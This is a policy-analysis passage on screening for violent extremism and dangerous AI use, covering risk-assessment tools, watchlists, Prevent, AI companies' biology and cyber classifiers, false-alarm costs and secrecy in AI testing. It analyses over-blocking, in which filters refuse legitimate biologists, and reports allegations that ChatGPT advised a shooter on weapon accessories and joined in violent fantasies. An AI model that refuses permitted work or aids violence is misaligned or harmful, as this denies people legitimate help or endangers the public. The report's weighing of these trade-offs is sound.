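*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan et al., 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants in total. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Clesle et al. (2024) also found that data on how well such tools predict violence were seldom available.

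TRAP-18 has been studied the most. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with violent outcomes, where 1 would be perfect, but results varied widely between studies. The researchers took most of their information from public sources, such as news articles, and already knew the outcomes. Somebody who knows that a man bombed a building will probably find more warning signs in his past than somebody who doesn't.

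Assessors don't always agree with each other, either. When two experienced researchers rated 50 cases with ERG22+, their agreement was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues, 33 trained practitioners who rated two cases reached only 0.47 and 0.59. On the first case, agreement was 0.55 among the experienced practitioners and 0.29 among the others. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, found good to excellent agreement with a similar tool, but the raters were again trained researchers, and they had extensive court files on 30 convicted terrorists.

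An imperfect tool can still be useful for assessing people already under suspicion. Suppose a tool catches 80 percent of future attackers and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. If police use it on 1,000 suspects, of whom 50 will attack, it flags 40 of the 50 and 190 others. About one in six flagged suspects will attack, compared with one in 20 of all the suspects, which would help the police decide whom to watch first. If an AI company used the same tool on its 100 million users, and 100 of them were planning attacks, it would flag 80 of the planners and about 20 million harmless people.

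A company also has little more than text to go on, while an assessor may have interviews and police records. Text can reveal a lot about an actual attacker. In a study by Kupper and Meloy, the manifestos of lone actors who had planned or carried out attacks contained enough information to rate 17 of the 18 TRAP-18 items, and showed an average of 4.5 of the eight warning behaviours. But everyone in the study was a known plotter or attacker, so it can't show how many angry users or crime writers would look the same.

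Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues consider these tools useful checklists but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone. An AI company could likewise use them to help trained staff review the few accounts that already look suspicious based on other evidence.

### Watchlists and referral schemes

The European Union screens air passengers by computer, comparing their booking data with police databases and with profiles of suspicious travellers. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights group EDRi, cites a European Commission finding that the automated step is wrong about five of every six people it identifies. Being right about one in six is far better than one in 1,050, probably partly because the system also looks for people involved in other serious crimes, who are more common than terrorists.

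In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted the large number of false alarms on condition that a person verifies each match. Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) argues that the court never dealt with the base-rate fallacy, and that officials facing thousands of false matches are unlikely to examine each one properly because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation.

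Screening against American terrorist watchlists can flag the wrong person, or correctly identify someone who perhaps should not be listed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that 40 percent of people first flagged as a possible match turn out to be somebody else. Of 268 listed Americans who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023, the government removed about a third. That share can't be applied to the whole list, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, and some removals may reflect new information.

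Britain's Prevent programme relies mainly on people to notice warning signs. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives refer anybody they think might be drawn into terrorism. Specialist police officers screen each referral, and a local panel called Channel decides whether to offer support, such as mentoring. The person can refuse the support, and a referral does not create a criminal record.

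The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) counts 8,778 referrals in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Of these, 80 percent left before reaching a panel, and panels adopted 17 percent as cases. An independent commission found that more than 90 percent of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 had raised no counterterrorism concern, according to the radio station Three FM.

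Some rejected referrals may have led people to help they needed, so not all of them should count as pure false alarms. Officials directed 62 percent of those who left before reaching a panel to other services, such as health or education. Adopting a case also doesn't prove that the person would have carried out an attack. The figures show how often specialists share the concern of the person who made the referral, which depends heavily on the type of concern. Panels adopted 34 percent of referrals about extreme right-wing views, but only 4 percent of those in which nobody had identified an ideology.

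Referrals to Prevent passed 10,000 in the year to September 2025, a rise of 39 percent, according to Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter-terror programme as cases surge*. In its *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the Home Office suggests that the growth in referrals for a fascination with extreme violence probably reflects greater awareness since the Southport stabbings of 2024. People report more readily after an attack, even if the number of dangerous people has not changed. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns that panels now discuss more borderline cases, which makes inconsistent decisions more likely. It also says that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that Prevent reduces terrorism.

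A screening scheme can flag the right person and still fail to stop an attack. A school referred Ali Harbi Ali to Prevent in 2014, and seven years later he murdered the Member of Parliament Sir David Amess (Anderson, 2025, *Lessons for Prevent*).

### Filters for biology and hacking

AI companies can avoid some of these difficulties by judging the request instead of the person. Anthropic uses classifiers, small AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead.

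Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked in this way. The company expected many false alarms and knew they would frustrate legitimate users, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The average can be this low even if the safeguards severely affect a few users. If 3 percent of sessions concern biology and the safeguards block all of them, the average is 3 percent, but biologists can't use the model for their work.

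In August the company reduced biology-related blocks by about 85 percent, mainly by allowing more everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. It continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the detector in the opening example cut its wrong flags by 85 percent without missing more planners, it would wrongly flag 15,000 people instead of 100,000, and about one flag in 160 would be right.

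Screening is difficult partly because the same work can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic deliberately blocks such dual-use requests, so it does not count blocking a virologist as a classifier error. Under this report's definition, the block is still a false alarm because the virologist is harmless. A company's published error rate can therefore be zero even if its filter blocks thousands of honest scientists.

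A more capable model can lead its developer to make screening more cautious again. Because Fable 5.1 was more capable at hacking, Anthropic gave its cyber classifiers a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless work. They still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch.

### What a false alarm costs

Anthropic justifies its broad filters on the grounds that misuse could cause catastrophic harm. This argument is stronger than it looks from the ratio of correct to incorrect flags, because a blocked answer harms an innocent user far less than an arrest would.

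Suppose each of the 100 planners has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, which is one expected death per planner. At $8.75 million per life, the US government figure used earlier, stopping the 95 planners the detector catches is worth about $830 million. If each false alarm costs a user $1 in wasted time, the 100,000 false alarms cost $100,000. Even if 99 percent of the benefit disappears because planners get the same help from another model, the detector is worth about $8.3 million.

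The defence fails if false alarms cost more. At $100 each, perhaps because they delay medical research, they cost $10 million in total, which is more than the remaining benefit. A company that refuses the same scientist every day can't assume that each refusal costs almost nothing.

Reporting people to the police needs much better evidence. If each report of a harmless person does $10,000 of damage, counting police time and the distress of being investigated, reporting all 100,000 costs $1 billion. This exceeds the $830 million benefit even if the police stop every planner. An independent and equally accurate second check cuts the wrong reports to 100, which cost $1 million, while stopping the 90 remaining planners is worth about $790 million. The same flag can therefore justify refusing an answer without justifying a call to the police. Closing an account falls between the two, since a harmless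 user may lose saved work or a tool they need for their job.

### Giving verified users more access

Companies can reduce the burden on researchers by checking who they are. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use. It also runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several models with looser biology safeguards.

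Verification works as a second check because it uses evidence from outside the conversation. A virologist and an attacker may ask the same question, but only the virologist can show that they work at a vaccine laboratory. The hackers who stole Mexican government records got past safeguards by posing as security testers, and a company that verified such claims might have caught the lie.

The check is much less effective against an expert with bad intentions. The Army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed it. If biologists pose most of the risk without AI, as in Righetti's model, a verification scheme gives the most access to the group with the most dangerous members. Companies therefore have good reason to keep monitoring verified users. They also need some way to give access to students and independent scientists, who may be harmless but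 have no institution to vouch for them.

### When to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The shooter had made threats on ChatGPT, according to *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Ali, 2026). By July the province was planning legal action against OpenAI for failing to notify the police (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

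The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described a media report's further allegations that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, and had engaged in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

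The best argument for reporting such a user is that the police can make the independent check that a company can't. They may be able to find out whether the person owns guns, has threatened anyone before or has recently bought ammunition. Threats repeated over several months, together with questions about weapons, are also much stronger evidence than one violent message.

The main argument against a low threshold is the number of reports. A company that passed on all 100,000 false alarms from the opening example would make about ten times as many reports in one round of screening as Prevent receives in a year. Investigating them would leave police less time for the few reports that mattered. Some troubled users might also stop confiding in a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help. A company could limit both problems by having trained staff review flagged accounts and reporting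 only those that combine a credible threat with a target, a weapon or signs of preparation.

The Tumbler Ridge attack doesn't show where the threshold should be. Anyone who reads the shooter's conversations now knows that an attack followed. Judging whether OpenAI should have called the police would also require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Studies of known attackers can't validate TRAP-18 for the same reason. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the attack, but the company is contesting the order, The Canadian Press reported in October.

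## Secrecy and overclassification

OpenAI and British Columbia's privacy commissioner are disputing who may see the evidence on a single attack. Forecasters have trouble getting evidence all the time, because governments and companies withhold many of the test results and records of failed plots that forecasts depend on. Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but American agencies learned after September 11 that secrecy can also keep information from the people trying to stop an attack.

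### Classified, overclassified and hazardous

Classification is a government's formal decision to keep information secret, at a level such as confidential, secret or top secret. Under American rules, an official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it belongs to a listed category, and its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security in a way the official can describe. If there is significant doubt, the official must leave it unclassified.

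Overclassification means classifying information that doesn't need to be secret, or classifying it at a higher level than its danger warrants. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of US federal inspectors general (CIGIE), uses a narrower working definition. It covers only information that doesn't meet the standards for classification at all, so it excludes a document marked "top secret" that should have been marked "secret".

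Information can be hazardous whether or not it is classified. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The risk may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to a method of attack can also be hazardous. Attackers have many methods to choose from, so a public debate about one can save them a long search, even if every fact in the debate was already published. For example, al-Zawahiri wrote in his memo that al-Qaeda's enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons.

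Some classified information is hazardous, such as a bomb design, but some is harmless, such as a canteen menu stamped "secret". Hazardous information can also be public, like the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. An AI company's test results are usually unclassified, even if they are dangerous, because the company owns them. Nuclear weapon design data is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it from the moment anyone creates it.

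### Why officials keep too much secret

An official may lose a job or go to prison for releasing harmful information, but will probably never be penalized for classifying a report needlessly. The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that agencies punished leaks but not failures to share information, and that nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of overclassification. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, told reporters that half of the classified documents he had reviewed did not need to be secret, according to OODA Loop (2004).

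The commission found that secrecy had obstructed the search for the hijackers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had information that would have helped identify one of them, Nawaf al Hazmi, in January 2000. Other agencies could have requested it, but none did. The commission blamed the "need to know" rule, under which people must show that they need information before they receive it. This rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need the information.

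As a remedy, the commission proposed that analysts separate what they know from how they learned it. A report would begin with the most widely shareable version that still made sense. Readers could request more detail, and each request would leave a record of who had asked.

The U.S. Congress took up overclassification in the *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010). The law requires training, promotes marking the secret parts of a document separately, and lets agencies consider accurate classification when they award cash bonuses. It also ordered inspectors general to evaluate their agencies by 2013 and again by 2016.

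Thirteen inspectors general contributed to the summary, and none found an agency that had paid such a bonus or punished anyone for a bad classification decision. At the Department of Homeland Security, 90 of 100 employees interviewed thought that rewards for challenging classifications might encourage unnecessary challenges. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* calls this concern speculation and says it is regrettable that the inspector general did not propose a trial of such rewards.

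### What the inspectors counted

Reviewers found mistakes almost everywhere they looked, but far less needless secrecy than Kean's remark suggests. The first row below comes from GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information*, which predates the Act, and the other rows come from the inspectors' summary.

| Documents reviewed | With marking errors or other discrepancies | With a doubtful or wrong classification |
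|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, before the Act (111) | 83% | 26% questioned by auditors |
| Pentagon, 2013 (220) | 70% | About 10% misclassified or overclassified |
| State Department, 2013 (34) | Not given | One overclassified |
| US Agency for International Development, 2013 (21) | 76% | None overclassified |
| Energy Department, 2016 (232) | 66% | 7% with major errors, including overclassification |

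The middle column is a poor measure of secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors* notes that one complaint at the Environmental Protection Agency concerned a label with a single slash instead of two. The Federation of American Scientists (2014) reported errors in 114 of 134 documents at the agency that runs American spy satellites, but that figure doesn't show how many of those documents should have been public.

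The last column probably understates the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objects that the Pentagon's inspectors examined how officials classified information but largely ignored what they classified and why. Most classification is derivative: an official repeats or summarises something already secret and copies its marking. An official who correctly copies a needlessly cautious marking therefore passes the inspection. Kean did judge whether the secrets deserved to be secret, although he had no random sample.

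Copying classification markings can also create new errors. The State Department's one overclassified document was a telegram that contained nothing secret. Its author, who had not taken the mandatory training, had carried over the marking from an earlier telegram.

It is hard to tell whether the Act helped. The number of inspectors general who found overclassification fell from five in 2013 to three in 2016, but the number who addressed the question also fell, from seven to four.

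### The bird flu papers

Scientists also argued about secrecy in 2011, over research that governments had funded but never classified. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

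In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The government relayed the request to the journals. It could not order them to comply because, under US policy, classification is the way to restrict federally funded basic research, and nobody had classified this work. The editors were willing to consider redaction if the government set up a way for legitimate researchers to get the missing details.

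No system for sharing the details only with qualified scientists was ready in time. Officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and to keep hundreds of them from passing the details on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system was impractical in the short term and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Countries where bird flu was circulating wanted to know which mutations to look for.

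The advisory board reconsidered in March, with revised manuscripts and new information. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than many had assumed. The board now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse and could help with surveillance. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

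Redaction could have withheld only the data. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference, and the request to censor it made news around the world, so the idea and attention hazards remained. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression can add to these hazards by convincing an adversary that a secret must be valuable. The 12–6 vote shows that well-informed people can read the same details and disagree about the danger.

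### Classified tests of AI models

The clearest example of justified secrecy in AI is testing whether models can help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic has worked on this since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's abilities and tests, Anthropic said that it did not run these tests itself or publish the results. The NNSA gave even Anthropic only overall scores and guidance.

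The agency and Anthropic also used secret knowledge without disclosing it. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see, and the company used it to train a filter for nuclear questions. In a test on invented prompts, the filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. This approach resembles the 9/11 Commission's proposal to begin with the most shareable version of an intelligence report.

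A US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, extended classified testing to hacking by requiring agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

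*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies met their August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework for testing AI models contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The NSA's deputy director also did not name the participating companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

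The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about the testing, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon released 132 pages of records. The AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The order requires a classified process for measuring cyber abilities, but it does not require the voluntary framework to be classified. Publishing a test question may help a hacker, but publishing who takes part and on what terms probably would not.

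Secrecy also makes a tester's independence harder to judge. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the US government's centre for AI safety, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If it published its methods and scores, outsiders could look for signs of political pressure instead of having to trust the people involved.

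Britain's AISI publishes much more, but it depends on companies for early access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. AISI later published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, so the interruption was temporary for OpenAI.

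### Redactions and private exercises

Companies also withhold parts of their safety reports. California's AI safety law requires developers to publish certain documents but lets them redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. These rules at least let readers tell whether the missing text is a virus protocol or a business plan, but they set no date for restoring it.

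Some influential evidence has never been published in full. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee about a six-month study with biosecurity experts and warned that within two to three years AI might supply all the missing pieces for a large biological attack. Anthropic briefed officials and published a summary, but it considered the detailed findings too sensitive to release. Senators could not compare the study's tasks with those in other studies, such as the experiment RAND published a few months later.

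Secrecy gives readers less reason to believe a warning, even when the warning is true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A company's private testers would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if it were, and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because they are cautious and nobody checks their work. A warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 14 percent. If outside checks cut the 60 percent to 10 percent, the same warning should raise the estimate to 50 percent.

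When a company reports only that its model "passed" an undisclosed test, readers likewise cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test was easy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI solely on trust in institutions.

### What secrecy costs a forecaster

Outsiders can't repeat a secret experiment or find its mistakes unless they are given access to it. Outside reviewers found the faulty formula in the government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment, for example, because DHS had asked them to examine it.

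Selective disclosure can mislead even if every group reports its results honestly. Suppose ten groups privately test a model that gives no real help, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeing a statistically significant benefit by luck. There is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will. If officials hear only about that one, they will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

Secrecy also makes base rates less reliable, because police and intelligence services don't disclose some failed plots, as the ricin example shows. A complete count of the plots in government files might do more than another laboratory trial to narrow Righetti's tenfold range for how often science graduates would attempt an attack.

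People without security clearances may also build the wrong test. Suppose secret records show which step is hard in the earlier plot with six fairly easy steps and one hard one, but an AI company's evaluators guess wrong and test an easy step. Even perfect help with that step would raise the plot's chance of success only from 1.3 to 1.6 percent, so the evaluators would report little danger and miss any help the model gave with the hard step.

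Giving more evaluators security clearances would help, but clearances take time to get and exclude many foreign researchers. Even inspectors at the US Transportation Department once lacked the clearances they needed to check the sources for 33 of the 49 documents in their sample.

### The case for keeping details secret

The best argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone, whereas a government that keeps a virus protocol secret can still publish it later. If publishing the protocol has a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which a modest gain in forecast accuracy would not justify.

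AI strengthens this argument in one respect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) warns that a model could memorise a dangerous method from a published paper and repeat it. Anyone who asked the right question could then learn a detail that few attackers would have found or understood in an obscure journal. Publishing a test of dangerous knowledge would give attackers a list of useful questions and correct answers. It would also make the test less reliable, because developers might train their next models on the answers.

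Secrecy can also do irreversible harm. The failure to circulate the NSA's information about al Hazmi in January 2000 could not be undone later. The argument for secrecy also applies only to details that would really help an attacker. It justifies withholding a protocol, but not the number of people in a trial, the success rate or the name of the organisation that ran it.

### Compromises

The most useful compromise is to publish the method and scores but withhold the dangerous content. For its virology test, SecureBio described how specialists wrote and checked the questions and how people and models scored, but restricted access to the questions. The US standards agency NIST has a similar reason to keep test data from developers, and its new evaluation platform grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Readers of such results can track changes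 between models but can't judge whether the questions measure what an attacker needs.

Outside reviewers with full access can fill that gap. Participants at a 2025 meeting on AI and biology proposed a public channel for findings and a restricted one for sensitive details, according to the Federation of American Scientists' report on the meeting. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's evidence on novel weapons shows how useful an outside check can be. Reviewers need to be free to publish their disagreements, including split votes like the one on Fouchier's paper, so that the public doesn't have to take their conclusions on trust too.

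Delaying publication works best when the danger will pass. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public, because a repaired flaw is much less use to an attacker. There is no comparable repair for a virus protocol, so a delay only postpones the harm unless it gives governments time to prepare vaccines or tighten controls on materials. Delay also leaves policymakers with outdated findings when models change quickly. One participant at the 2025 meeting complained that policymakers were relying on research published in 2024 about models from 2022. Scores should therefore be published quickly, even if some details are permanently withheld.

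A stated reason and an expiry date would make each restriction easier to challenge. American classifiers are supposed to set a date or event for declassification, but a date achieves little if somebody still has to review every page. President Obama gave agencies until December 2013 to clear a backlog of historically valuable records at least 25 years old, and they missed the deadline. Restrictions on AI tests could instead lapse automatically unless an official renewed them and gave a new reason.

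The same approach would suit records of attempted attacks. A government could publish a yearly count of disrupted plots by type of weapon and the stage each plot had reached, after a delay long enough to protect investigations and trials. This would give forecasters a much better estimate of how many people attempt attacks, without having to name a suspect, an informant or a working method.
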